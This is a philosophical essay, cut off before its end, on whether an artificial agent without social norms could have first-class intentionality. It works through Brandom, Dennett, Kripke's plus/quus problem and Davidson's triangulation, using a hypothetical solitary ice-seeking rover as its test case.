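# Could an artificial agent that follows no social norms have first-class intentionality?

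## What is first-class intentionality?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about the weather has it, and so do a hope for rain, a weather map and the sentence "It is raining". Intending to do something is just one example. First-class intentionality, a narrower notion from the American philosopher Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994), is the intentionality of those who attribute beliefs and aims to others. Brandom contrasts it with a second-class kind, which animals and chess computers have when people attribute beliefs and aims to them.

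According to Brandom, first-class intentionality exists only in communities whose members hold one another to norms, or standards of what one ought to say and do. If so, an artificial agent that follows no social norms would have at most second-class beliefs. Many philosophers reject Brandom's premise and argue that causes, information, evolution or training can make an inner state about something without a community.

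### Aboutness, content and error

The nearest synonym for intentionality is "aboutness", as Speaks (2007) notes in *Intentionality*. A film can be about Paris, but Paris is not about anything. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that aboutness is odd compared with ordinary relations such as sitting next to someone. Nobody can sit next to a person who does not exist, but children believe in Santa Claus, and believing in him differs from believing in Poseidon, though neither exists. A belief about a frog would be a different belief if it were about a house. What someone believes about a thing can also depend on how the thing is described. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, whoever sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is.

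The content of a state is what it represents, and this determines the conditions under which the state is true or accurate. One person may think that London is crowded while another thinks that it is half empty. Their thoughts are about the same city but differ in content, and at least one of them misrepresents it. Any theory of intentionality has to allow for misrepresentation. If a state simply represented whatever caused it, it could never be mistaken.

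Dennett and Haugeland illustrate error with a soft-drink machine that takes US quarters. A quarter puts the machine's coin detector into a certain state, and so does a good enough slug. It is natural to say that the machine mistook the slug for a quarter because of the purposes of its designers, owners and users. Physics alone gives no reason to call the device a quarter detector that sometimes errs rather than a quarter-or-slug detector that never does. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, whose quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 were made on US quarter stock and work in the same machines. Once its new owners use it to collect balboas, the detector's state is correct when a quarter-balboa causes it and mistaken when a US quarter does, though nothing inside the machine has changed.

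The detector has derived intentionality, which means that its aboutness comes from an outside interpreter. Words on a page have the same kind, and so does an encyclopedia, even after someone loads it into a computer that answers typed questions. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has without an outside interpreter. Most people would suppose their own thoughts have it, and philosophers such as Jerry Fodor, John Searle and Fred Dretske agree. Daniel Dennett denies that anything has it. He argues that a shopping list on paper has derived intentionality, and that if the shopper memorises the list, whatever stores it in the brain has exactly the same status as the ink.

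### The intentional stance

That denial rests on a theory of what people do when they attribute beliefs. Dennett (1971) set it out in *Intentional Systems* by asking how an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. The opponent could take what Dennett calls the physical stance and trace the physical causes through the circuits, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the opponent relies on knowing the program and assumes that every part does its job. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. That left the intentional stance, in which the opponent assumes that the computer has information about the board and the goal of winning, works out the most rational move given both, and expects that move.

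People predict animals in the same way. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can tell which way it will go without studying mice in mazes. Dennett did not claim in 1971 that the computer or the mouse *really* has beliefs. We could call what we attribute to them "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. On this early definition, a thing was an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain or predict its behaviour.

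The definition looks too generous. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considers the lectern in a lecture room. One could describe it as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will not move. The lectern does not qualify because the stance gives the audience no predictive power that they lacked before.

A thermostat is a slightly better candidate. We can say that it believes the room is too cold, but with different attachments the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its state is about heat. Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat the ability to see occupants shivering, hear their complaints, use some knowledge of geography, and choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other settings in which the same inner organisation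 would work, and makes it more reasonable to say that the thermostat's states are about heat and about this room.

By then Dennett had also dropped the suggestion that belief depends on who is watching. Martian physicists who could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from the positions of particles would still miss something if they did not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order for shares. That pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it, although only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires can see it. Dennett develops this point in his later paper "Real Patterns". People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter. The online essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* applies the theory to language models and argues that the stance is the best tool available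 for explaining their behaviour.

### Brandom's two classes

In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom accepts much of this, then turns to the person making the predictions. Dennett's basic rule is to attribute to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and to expect it to do what it ought to do given them. The mouse only has to behave in a way that makes this rule useful for predicting it, but the observer has to take the mouse to believe something in particular and judge what would be reasonable for a creature that believed it. The mouse has beliefs in the second-class sense, while the observer has first-class intentionality.

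Brandom thinks that nobody can understand second-class intentionality without first-class intentionality, because otherwise the explanation faces a regress. Suppose that having beliefs consists in being a fit object for someone else's attributions. Explaining the mouse's beliefs then requires an observer who attributes them. Attributing a belief is itself an intentional act, so the observer's intentionality needs explaining too, and if that requires a further observer, the same problem recurs. There must therefore be attributors whose intentionality does not depend on an outside observer. Brandom identifies them as members of a community who attribute beliefs to each other.

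Philosophers who do not accept Brandom's solution see the same gap. *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality* (Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2015) reports Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne's version of the worry, which is that theories like Dennett's need to explain the concepts of belief and desire that a person must already have to take up the intentional stance.

The regress is a problem for Dennett's 1971 definition, which ties an intentional system to an actual predictor. But the 1981 version requires only that the intentional stance would predict the creature's behaviour, so a mouse on an island that nobody ever visits still has whatever beliefs mice have. Brandom can still say that our *concept* of the mouse's belief depends on our understanding of attribution. That is a weaker claim, because it concerns what we need in order to explain the mouse's belief, not what the mouse needs in order to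 have it.

Laurier (2001), in *Non-Conceptually Contentful Attitudes in Interpretation*, objects to a different assumption behind the ranking, that only creatures with concepts can treat anything as having content. Laurier regards this as "little more than an empirical conjecture". Brandom's own programme requires creatures that can hold each other to some norms in practice before any of them has concepts. If they can do that, it is hard to see why they could not also treat each other, in practice, as having simple contentful states. Second-class creatures could then do some of the attributing that was supposed to distinguish first-class ones.

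### Three questions in one

"First-class intentionality" can mean at least three things:

- (a) being able to attribute beliefs to others;
- (b) having content that no outsider confers;
- (c) having states with the propositional content of real beliefs, the kind that a "that" clause expresses, as in "she believes that the shop is shut".

A small child who does not yet realize that other people have beliefs might think that her ball is under the sofa. She has a reason, since she saw it roll there, and she draws a conclusion, since she fetches a stick to get it out. Her thought seems to have propositional content that does not derive from anyone else, yet she cannot attribute beliefs to anyone. The case is plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls beliefs about others' beliefs "higher-order intentionality", and since David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees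 have a "theory of mind", psychologists have studied whether apes can form such beliefs and how children come to form them.

The question-answering encyclopedia differs from the child in nearly every respect. Its entries have propositional content, but all of that content derives from the people who wrote them. Suppose a programmer adds a module that records what each user has read and predicts what that user will think about Napoleon. The system now attributes beliefs fairly well, but if its records mean something only because people set them up and read them, it still has no content of its own.

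A creature may have aboutness that doesn't depend on an outsider, yet have no state with the content of a belief. A tick, for example, hangs from a branch until it smells the butyric acid on a mammal's skin, then lets go, runs about in the fur until it finds warmth, and burrows. Kiverstein and Rietveld count this as real directedness towards the world, but think it involves no representation that could be true or false.

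A theory can try to tie the three readings together again. According to Laurier, the American philosopher Donald Davidson did so by holding that nobody can have thoughts without the concept of belief, which includes the idea of getting something right or wrong. The child in the example would then have no thoughts at all. Laurier replies that one can think that it is raining without thinking that anyone thinks so, so it should be possible to credit a creature with the simple thought but not with thoughts about thoughts. Laurier grants that this doesn't prove Davidson wrong and shows only that his principle is not true by virtue of the concepts alone. Brandom requires less than Davidson, since he holds that a thinker must be able to treat others in practice as believing things but need not have the concept of belief.

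The question about artificial agents combines three questions. Could a machine that follows no social norms attribute beliefs to others? Could its states be about things without getting their meaning from designers or users? Could those states have the content of a belief, such as the belief that there is ice behind a ridge? A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others unless a further argument connects them.

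### What it is to lack social norms

Someone follows the rule "keep left" when she walks on the left of a path because she takes the rule to bind her, and counts drifting to the right as a mistake. Someone who walks on the left because it is shady conforms to the rule without following it. Beasley, in *Pragmatism About Content Through Pluralism About Intentionality*, traces this distinction to Kant, for whom rational beings can act by endorsing a rule rather than merely matching it unknowingly. A norm is social when other people help to keep it in force by how they treat the agent, such as by correcting her or holding her responsible.

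Some behaviour is hard to classify as either following a norm or merely conforming to one. A girl who has learned to ride a bicycle corrects her balance when she senses she is losing it, with no rule in mind. Kiverstein and Rietveld think a norm governs her correction, though its standard is a better grip on the situation rather than truth. Someone who thinks that following a norm requires grasping the rule will say that she only conforms to one.

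"An agent without social norms" is also a loose description. It could mean an agent that never speaks, such as a sheepdog, which still lives among people who correct it all day. It could mean an agent that lives alone, like Robinson Crusoe, although he brought a language and many standards to the island, and a creature that had always been alone would have neither. Or it could mean an agent that talks fluently but that nobody holds to what it says, so it can contradict itself or break a promise without consequence. An argument that belief requires language would rule out beliefs in the sheepdog but not in the talker. If belief requires being answerable to others, the talker seems to lack beliefs, and Crusoe's case depends on whether his past life among others is enough.

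### The lone rover

Suppose a rover is on an uninhabited planet. Its engineers gave it wheels, sensors, a memory and a learning procedure that strengthens whatever has led it to collect ice. They lost contact with it before it had learned anything. Nobody gave it a map, a vocabulary or examples to copy. The rover has since learned to get around by trial and error. Its memory now holds a map of its surroundings, which is a grid of states that change as it drives and steer it around boulders it has encountered before.

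One day the rover's sensors pick up a trace of vapour above a ridge, and the part of its map that covers the ground behind the ridge enters the state that has accompanied ice elsewhere. The rover drives round the ridge and finds dry gravel. It revises the map and heads for another site. It has never sent or received a message, and no other agent has corrected it.

The rover has never met anything that has beliefs, and nothing in its training required it to attribute beliefs to others. It cannot do so, and in that sense it plainly lacks first-class intentionality. Whether its map has content of its own is much less clear. The map may have represented ice behind the ridge, in which case it was wrong, or only vapour above the ridge, in which case it was accurate. Perhaps we supply the meaning "ice", as the owners of the drinks machine supply the meaning "quarter" for its detector. The revision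 of the map is also open to dispute. It might show that the rover has a standard by which the old map was mistaken, or only that a new input produced a new state, as it does in a thermostat.

An observer with a telescope could predict the rover's drive round the ridge by attributing to it a belief that there was ice there and a desire to get it. For Dennett, having beliefs consists in such predictions succeeding across many drives. Brandom could accept all these predictions and still call the rover's beliefs second-class, because only the observer attributes beliefs.

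## Why might having beliefs require a community that follows norms?

Brandom ranks the rover's beliefs as second-class because of an argument about norms that runs through *Making It Explicit*. It starts from an idea of Kant's and draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about rules in *Philosophical Investigations*. The main steps are these:

1. To believe something is to be committed to what follows from it.
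2. People can honour or breach a commitment, so there must be a standard that settles which they have done.
3. Explicit rules cannot be the most basic standards, because people can apply a rule rightly or wrongly, and that calls for a further standard.
4. Regularities in behaviour cannot be the basic standards either, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits many regularities.
5. Norms therefore depend on attitudes, that is, on creatures treating acts in practice as correct or incorrect.
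6. A standard must be able to differ from what any one person takes it to be. Otherwise whatever seemed right to that person would be right.
7. Only individuals who keep track of one another's commitments can make room for that difference, so only members of a community have beliefs that need no outside interpreter.

### Belief as commitment

In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* (2015), Brandom argues that beliefs bind people in the same way that promises do. Someone can promise to spend all of tomorrow working in the office and also promise to drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon, even though she cannot keep both promises. Similarly, someone who believes that her pet is a mammal is committed to its being a vertebrate, even if she has never thought about backbones. If she also believes that it is a squid, her commitments conflict, and she is entitled to neither until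 she gives one up.

For Brandom, the content of a belief consists in its inferential relations to other claims. *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing* compares a person who reports that a light is red with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The two may respond to exactly the same lights, but only the person can tell what follows from the light's being red, what would be evidence for it and what it rules out. The parrot's noise therefore does not express the concept *red*.

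A functionalist, who explains mental states by their causes and effects, could accept much of this and say that the relations are causal, in that believing one thing tends to make people believe another. Brandom replies that such theories have trouble with inconsistent beliefs. For example, a microbiologist might conclude from a patient's symptoms that a bacterium is *E. coli*, which should not keep a violet stain, and then see it turn purple. She is committed to two incompatible claims and has to find out whether the symptoms, the stain or something else misled her. Brandom argues that if each belief were simply a state that caused certain behaviour, she could not have both, because nobody can be in two states that cause incompatible behaviour.

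This objection is not very strong. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, even though the foam stops it from breaking. Likewise, a belief can tend to cause behaviour that another belief blocks. Brandom has a better reason for talking about commitments. Causes determine only what a believer *will* conclude, but the content of a belief seems to bear on what she *should* conclude.

Even that is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists several philosophers, including Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi, who deny that meaning is normative in this sense. They agree that "blue" is correct of some things and incorrect of others, but do not think it follows that anyone has an obligation. If they are right, a belief needs conditions under which it is true, but the believer need not be bound by any norm. Something still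 has to fix those conditions, and Brandom's arguments about rules and regularities are a challenge for any account of what does.

### The regress of rules

Many norms are explicit rules, such as the rule that a bishop in chess moves diagonally. Brandom argues that norms cannot all be rules, even if we count unwritten rules that we have learned without noticing, because a rule helps only those who can already apply it correctly.

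The philosopher Saul Kripke gives an example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose we explain addition with the rule "Put one number of marbles in a heap, put the other number in a second heap, push the heaps together and count the result." A pupil who follows this will get the right answer only if she means by "count" what we mean. Perhaps she *quounts* instead. To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, either of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is always 5. We could give her a rule for counting, but she might understand the words in that rule in an unusual way too.

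If following a norm always required following a rule about how to apply it, nobody could follow any norm, because each rule would need another. Brandom concludes that explicit rules depend on norms that are implicit in practice. For example, people can count correctly and can tell when someone has miscounted without consulting instructions.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's best-known example shows what is wrong with the view that a practice is just a regularity in what people do. On that view, someone who has always added has a practice of adding, and makes a mistake when she departs from it.

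Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. (Kripke picks a small number for convenience. Everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so there is always some number larger than any of them.) Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, *quus*. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes the function like this:

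x ⊕ y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

The two functions give the same answers for every sum she has done so far:

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The sceptic asks what fact about her made "plus" mean addition, so that 125 is the answer that fits what she meant. The sceptic does not question her arithmetic or her memory, and everyone agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. Her past answers do not determine which function she meant, because they fit both, along with endless others that start to differ from addition at 58, at 1,000 or at some number that nobody will ever write down.

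Kripke has three objections to the reply that she meant addition because she *would* have answered 125 if anyone had asked. First, her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and a version of quus could differ from plus only for those. Second, she may also be disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford entry describes a woman who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she means a different function and gets it right. Third, a disposition is a fact about what someone will say, whereas what she meant is supposed to bear on what she *should* say.

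Brandom calls this the problem of gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get a desired result. Whatever someone does next, we can describe a pattern that includes it and everything she did before. To call what she does next a mistake, we have to say which of these patterns she was supposed to follow, and her behaviour alone does not determine that.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that if the sceptic's arguments about words work at all, they work against anything that has content, mental or not. Suppose that before the rover reached the ridge, its map entered the same state at 40 sites, all of which had both ice and a trace of vapour. Those cases fit "ice", "vapour nearby" and "ice at the first 40 sites and gravel after that" equally well. A count of past cases clearly cannot rule out the unwanted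 interpretations, though defenders of causal and evolutionary theories believe that their theories can.

### Treating acts as correct

According to Brandom, norms are based on people treating each other's acts as correct or incorrect, rather than on rules or regularities. He imagines a community in which anyone who wants to enter a certain hut must first show a leaf from a certain tree. Nobody has stated the rule, but when someone walks in without a leaf, the others beat him with sticks, which shows that they take him to have done something wrong.

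Beating someone is also behaviour, so the gerrymandering problem applies to it as much as to addition. The beatings so far may fit both the rule "show a leaf" and the rule "show a leaf until next winter, and a feather after that". If the norm were whatever regularity the beatings followed, Brandom would face the same problem again. He responds that punishments can also be right or wrong. If someone beat a man who had shown his leaf, that would be a mistake. A punishment can even be a change in normative status. For example, the offender might lose the right to attend the weekly festival, even though he could still walk there.

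Brandom therefore does not try to explain norms in non-normative terms. On his view there are norms at every level, each resting on practices of assessment that can themselves be assessed. This may disappoint readers who hoped for a reduction. Defenders of solitary thinkers have also raised a more specific objection. If a community can have norms that do not reduce to behaviour, it is not obvious why an individual cannot.

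Brandom needs a further reason for bringing in other people, and finds it in Wittgenstein. If a man living entirely alone calls a certain sensation "S", and the only check on his use of "S" is whether it seems right to him, then he cannot use it wrongly. A standard must be something a person can be mistaken about, so Wittgenstein concludes that in such a case "we can't talk about 'right'".

### Keeping score on a bear

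Brandom models how people hold each other to standards as a game in which every player keeps score. Each player keeps track of what each speaker is committed to and what she is entitled to. In this model, understanding a claim means knowing how it changes those commitments and entitlements.

Suppose Mara tells Tom, "There's a bear near the camp." Tom adds this to her commitments, along with everything he thinks follows from it. He believes all the bears in the valley are grizzlies, so he takes Mara to be committed to there being a grizzly near the camp, though she may not know what kinds of bear live there. He also credits her with some further entitlements. If she is entitled to say there's a bear nearby, then other things being equal she is entitled to say that any food they leave out will be gone by morning. She isn't committed to that second claim, because she may also know that the bear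 has just eaten.

Then Tom remembers that Mara said at breakfast that nothing bigger than a fox lives in the valley. The two claims are incompatible, so while she stands by both, he counts her as entitled to neither. "You said there was nothing bigger than a fox," he tells her. "I was wrong," says Mara. Tom stops counting the breakfast claim among her commitments, and she can again be entitled to the claim about the bear.

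Her claim also changes Tom's position. By asserting something, a speaker gives others permission to repeat it and becomes responsible for defending it. When Lena comes out of her tent and asks Tom how he knows about the bear, he can answer "Mara told me" and leave Mara to defend the claim. Lena says that there is no bear, and that Mara must have seen the tracks of the ranger's dog. Mara now has to give them a reason, so she says that the prints on the bank have five toes and a dog's have four. If Lena has no reply, Mara keeps her right to the claim. If Mara had been unable to answer, she would still have been committed to the claim, but she would have lost her right to it, and Tom would have lost the right to repeat it on her word.

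So far the game is only about which claims follow from which. Brandom's *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing* addresses how a claim can be *about* something. Suppose that later that night Mara points at a dark shape by the bins and says, "That's the bear, and it's limping." Lena has a better view and can see that it is the ranger's dog. She can report that Mara believes the bear is limping, in words Mara would accept. She can also say that Mara believes *of the ranger's dog* that it is a bear and is limping. Mara would never put it that way. Lena has used her own view of the facts to specify what Mara is talking about.

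Lena has a practical reason for doing this. She doesn't believe that there is a bear by the bins, so she cannot use Mara's claim as it stands. Once she works out that the claim is about the dog, she can conclude that the dog has hurt its leg. In Brandom's account, talk of what beliefs are about arises from this need to use other people's claims in one's own reasoning. Lena can also recognize that Mara's belief is about the dog and misrepresents it, because she keeps track of Mara's commitments separately from her own.

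### Individuals rather than the community

If norms depend on other people, the simplest proposal is that the community decides what counts as correct. Kripke offers something like this on Wittgenstein's behalf. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke accepts that no fact about a speaker makes her mean plus rather than quus, and asks instead when we are justified in saying that she means plus. Roughly, we are justified when her answers agree with ours often enough, especially for easy sums. This practice is useful because anyone buying five apples wants a grocer who counts as other people do. But it gives us no way to assess someone considered entirely on her own.

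Brandom thinks this gives the community too much authority. If correctness were agreement with the community, a whole community could never be wrong, yet everyone in Mara's valley might call the same large dog a bear and be mistaken. The British philosopher Crispin Wright (1984), whose earlier book on Wittgenstein is one of Brandom's targets, concedes part of the point. Wright thinks communal practice can support a "thinner" notion of correctness in the use of words, but that a community can no more establish objective meaning than a solitary speaker can, because its past answers, like hers, are finite and fit both plus and quus.

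Brandom also objects that only the individual members of a community assess anything, and they often disagree. We could count only the verdicts of competent members, but deciding which members are competent is already a normative judgement.

He therefore replaces what he calls the "I-we" relation, between an individual and the group, with an "I-thou" relation between one scorekeeper and another. Lena distinguishes what Mara takes herself to be committed to from what Mara is really committed to, given how things are. Tom can draw the same distinction for Lena, and Mara can draw it for Tom. No one's score is official. Each of them treats the facts as something that anyone can get wrong, even all of them together.

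This lets Brandom say that everyone might be mistaken, which Kripke's account does not allow. It is less clear that it produces a genuine standard of correctness. When Lena corrects Mara, there are two opinions about the shape by the bins instead of one, and a third from Tom would not obviously supply a standard for judging them. Brandom replies that scorekeepers need not agree on what is correct, but they share the distinction between being correct and being taken to be correct. That seems a good account of how people come to *have* the idea of objective correctness. It is harder to see how it explains what makes one of them right, which the argument against regularities appeared to require.

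If the account succeeds, original intentionality belongs primarily to communities, though a community need not have a mind of its own. On this account, Mara's beliefs have their content because she and others keep score on each other, which is how Brandom stops the regress of observers. Anyone studying the rover would find no scorekeeping.

The rover is more sophisticated than the parrot. Its state representing the ground behind the ridge affects its route and the rest of its map, which is at least a little like the way a commitment has consequences. Brandom would say that these are only causal transitions. When the rover finds gravel, one state replaces another, whereas the microbiologist has two commitments that she is responsible for reconciling. Nobody treats the rover as having had no right to its old map entry, so for Brandom it has no commitments and, strictly speaking, no beliefs.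 He says much the same of apes and chess computers. Some critics of the argument maintain that the rover's own later readings could count as a check on its earlier ones. If so, the rover could make a mistake without belonging to a community.

### Davidson's triangle

Donald Davidson also concluded that thinkers need other thinkers, but his argument does not use commitments or scorekeeping. It is spread across several decades of essays that the philosophers Lepore and Ludwig describe as compressed and even cryptic. It grew out of the question of how someone who knows nothing of a stranger's language or beliefs could work out both. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces Davidson's conclusion about thought and communication to the constraints on such an interpreter.

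Davidson's principle that a thinker needs the concept of belief goes back to "Thought and Talk" (1975), which explains how someone interpreting a stranger's speech uses that concept. She assumes that most of what the stranger says is true, because otherwise she could not start interpreting him. Sometimes he accepts a sentence that she takes to be false, and she explains this by saying that he *believes* it. The concept of belief thus lets her distinguish what someone holds true from what is true, and Davidson thinks that we have it only because we interpret one another's speech.

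"Rational Animals" (1982) gives the argument in three stages. First, having a belief requires having many others, since nobody can wonder whether a gun is loaded without some idea of what guns are. Second, having a belief requires having the concept of belief. Third, having that concept requires language. Davidson supports the second claim with an example about surprise. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, and not just change his mind, he must notice that his earlier belief was false, which means he has a belief about a belief.

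Later papers, including "The Second Person" (1992), add an argument that Davidson calls triangulation. A child says "table" when there is a table in front of her. The table caused her response, but so did the light it reflected and the activity in her optic nerve, and we can't tell from the child alone which of these her word is about. Suppose a parent also responds to the table and notices the child's responses. The parent's response involves different light and different nerves, but the two causal chains meet at the table, so both the parent and the child are responding to the table.

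The second person also makes error possible. If the child and her parent usually respond to the same things, and one day the child says "table" when the parent does not, one of them can attribute the difference to a mistake. Davidson does not think this is enough for thought. Two dogs chasing a rabbit react to the rabbit and to each other, but he thinks that without language neither could understand that the other had made a mistake.

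The weakest part of the argument is the demand for a *concept* of belief. According to *Davidson's Master Argument*, nothing in triangulation requires the participants to have such a concept in any demanding sense. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that Davidson's premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes meaning partway through, which makes the argument invalid. The triangulation argument might still work on its own, but it would then show that a thinker needs a companion, not a language.

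The rover fails all of Davidson's tests. It changed its map when it found gravel, but nothing suggests that it compared the ground with what it had previously believed, so it was not surprised in Davidson's sense. There is also no second creature to settle whether the rover's state concerned the ice, the vapour or the molecules that touched its sensor. The observer with the telescope can see the rover and the ridge, but she cannot fill that role because the rover does not respond to her, which leaves Davidson's triangle incomplete.

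How much follows from this depends on how we read Davidson. Most readers take him to deny that creatures without language have thoughts. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, argues that Davidson is instead a radical sceptic about whether they do. On that reading, we have no good grounds for saying that the rover believed there was ice behind the ridge, but we cannot rule it out.

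Brandom and Davidson would both require more than company. If a second rover landed nearby, and each learned to drive towards whatever the other drove towards, the two would form a triangle with the ice, as the dogs do with the rabbit. Davidson would say that they still needed a language in which one could take the other to be wrong. Brandom would look at how the second rover responded if the first signalled "ice" and it found gravel. It would have to treat the first as having claimed something that it now had to defend or withdraw, rather than merely become less likely to follow such signals.

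## Does the argument from rules exclude a solitary thinker?

Even if beliefs need a standard of correctness, it does not follow that only a community can supply one. Long before Brandom wrote, Robert Kirk proposed a counterexample in "Rationality without Language" (1967), where he imagined a species of ingenious engineers who have no language and no social life. Griffin (2018), in *Brandom and the brutes*, finds the case persuasive.

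To test Brandom's argument, suppose that one of these creatures hatches alone and never meets another of its kind. It wants to roof over a pit where it keeps food, so it stretches a fresh vine across the top, bites it off at the far edge and goes to look for a branch of the same length. The branch it brings back does not reach across the pit. The creature lays the vine along the branch, and the two match. Then it stretches the vine across the pit again and finds that the vine is now too short, because it has shrunk in drying. It throws the vine away, measures the pit with a dry one and fetches a longer branch.

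We naturally say that the engineer believed the branch was long enough, discovered that it was not, and worked out that the vine had caused the mistake. If that is literally true, a creature can have beliefs and correct them without a community. Brandom could reply that the description is merely useful to us, like saying that a chess computer wants to protect its queen. Does his argument about rules give us any reason to treat the engineer like the chess computer?

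### Enough or required?

Near the start of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom writes that he aims to give sufficient conditions for social practices to count as linguistic. The preface, which Laurier quotes, describes his conditions as "sufficient (though perhaps not necessary)". So even if keeping score on one another is enough to give people's claims content, it does not follow that a creature who keeps no score has no contentful states.

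Griffin thinks Brandom's description of his own project is too modest, because much of the book argues for necessary conditions. For example, Brandom says that the contents of the beliefs and aims behind intelligent action presuppose "linguistic social practices". Yet he first explains propositional content as whatever can serve as a premise or conclusion of an inference. Griffin accepts that explanation and agrees that giving and asking for reasons is enough to confer such content, but he cannot find an argument that it is required. The engineer seems to make an inference without giving or asking for reasons when he reasons that the vine is as long as the pit is wide and the branch is as long as the vine, so the branch will reach.

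Griffin also suspects that Brandom confuses what it takes to ascribe a belief with what it takes to have one. We need language to describe the engineer's inference, but we also need language to describe its digestion, which doesn't depend on language.

Brandom could answer that he is discussing only "discursive intentionality", the most sophisticated kind. Griffin calls this phrase "a bit of a Trojan horse", because Brandom defines it to cover every creature that has beliefs in the full sense, though it seems to refer only to creatures who can talk about their beliefs. If he restricts it to those creatures, his claim avoids the objection but leaves open whether the engineer has beliefs.

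A better answer is that the case for necessity rests on an argument by elimination, not on the details of scorekeeping. The argument is that neither explicit rules nor regularities in behaviour can be the basic standards, which is supposed to leave only social practices. This reply is fair, so Griffin's point shifts the burden of proof to Brandom but does not show that he is wrong. But an argument by elimination fails if the list of candidates is incomplete, or if the objections to the rejected candidates also apply to the favoured one.

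### Communities are finite too

Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, argues that the sceptic's problem about addition arises for communities as well as individuals. The sceptic pointed out that a woman's past sums fit both plus and quus. But everyone else has also done only finitely many sums, and some functions agree with addition on all of those and differ from it elsewhere. If her finite record doesn't settle which function she means, a community's finite record doesn't settle it either.

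Agreement with other people is not what makes a judgement correct. If everyone else began to say that 57 + 68 is 5, the one person who still said 125 would be right. Agreement can set the standard in other activities, such as playing in an orchestra. Blackburn considers an orchestra whose players have no score and no memory of how a piece should go. A violinist playing alone could not play a wrong note, but if most of the others are playing notes from the chord of C major and she plays a C sharp, she is wrong by the standard of harmony.

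In *Normativity and Community*, Martin Kusch (2002) defends the view that rules exist only in communities, and borrows a reply from the philosopher Donna Summerfield. A community as a whole may be unable to distinguish what seems right to it from what is right, but each member can, because the others can reject what seems right to her. Kusch thinks critics miss this because they treat the community as one large individual.

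Summerfield identifies a real difference between the two cases, but it is a difference between what one person accepts and what other people accept, and Brandom himself denies that being correct is the same as having others agree. His account requires the others to be enforcing one particular standard, but they have rejected only a finite number of uses, and those rejections are consistent with many different standards.

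In *Making it Implicit*, Hattiangadi (2003) raises this problem for Brandom's own account. She imagines John and Emma, who belong to the kind of community Brandom starts with, where people sanction one another but do not yet have concepts. John points at something and says, "That's red." Emma becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances but not others, and later she does punish him. She may have been holding him to the claim that the thing is not blue, or to the claim that it is not *grue*, a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

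Emma cannot have had one of these claims in mind, since she has no concepts. Her dispositions cannot settle which it is either, if Brandom is right that dispositions never pick out a single rule. And if we say she grasps the rule she is enforcing, we must explain what makes her grasp of it correct, which restarts the regress of rules. Hattiangadi also considers whether we could settle what Emma is doing by interpreting her, as an anthropologist might. But Brandom cannot make her practice depend on our talk, because he wants to use practices like hers to explain explicit talk about norms.

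Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, replies that Hattiangadi treats sanctions as a kind of conditioning. But some sanctions change what a person is entitled to do, as when a community bars someone from a festival, and these make sense only within a system of norms. According to Salis, Brandom never meant to build norms out of dispositions. People who take part in a practice already know what an offender did wrong. An outsider who insists on inferring this from their behaviour has given up the participants' perspective, which Brandom thinks is indispensable.

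This is probably the best defence of Brandom, but it undermines his case against the engineer. If a community can have a definite norm that outsiders cannot identify from its behaviour, then we cannot conclude that the engineer has no standard just because its behaviour fits several. Blackburn had made a similar point about Kripke's community, whose members regard one another as following the same rule. The individual, he writes, "just borrows the trick" and regards himself as faithful to what he meant yesterday.

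Blackburn and Hattiangadi show that the finiteness of behaviour cannot make a community necessary, because if it is a problem for a solitary thinker, it is also a problem for a community. This does not show that a solitary thinker is possible, since a community might still be necessary for some other reason. The usual suggestion is that other people can challenge the thinker.

### Correcting an earlier self

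Blackburn suggests that the members of a community are related to one another as a person is to herself at different times. If Lena can check Mara's claim about a bear, perhaps the engineer can check today what it did yesterday. Kusch quotes the philosopher Michael Esfeld's reply that two people who disagree can press each other until they agree, but a past self cannot reply, so the present self's judgment always stands.

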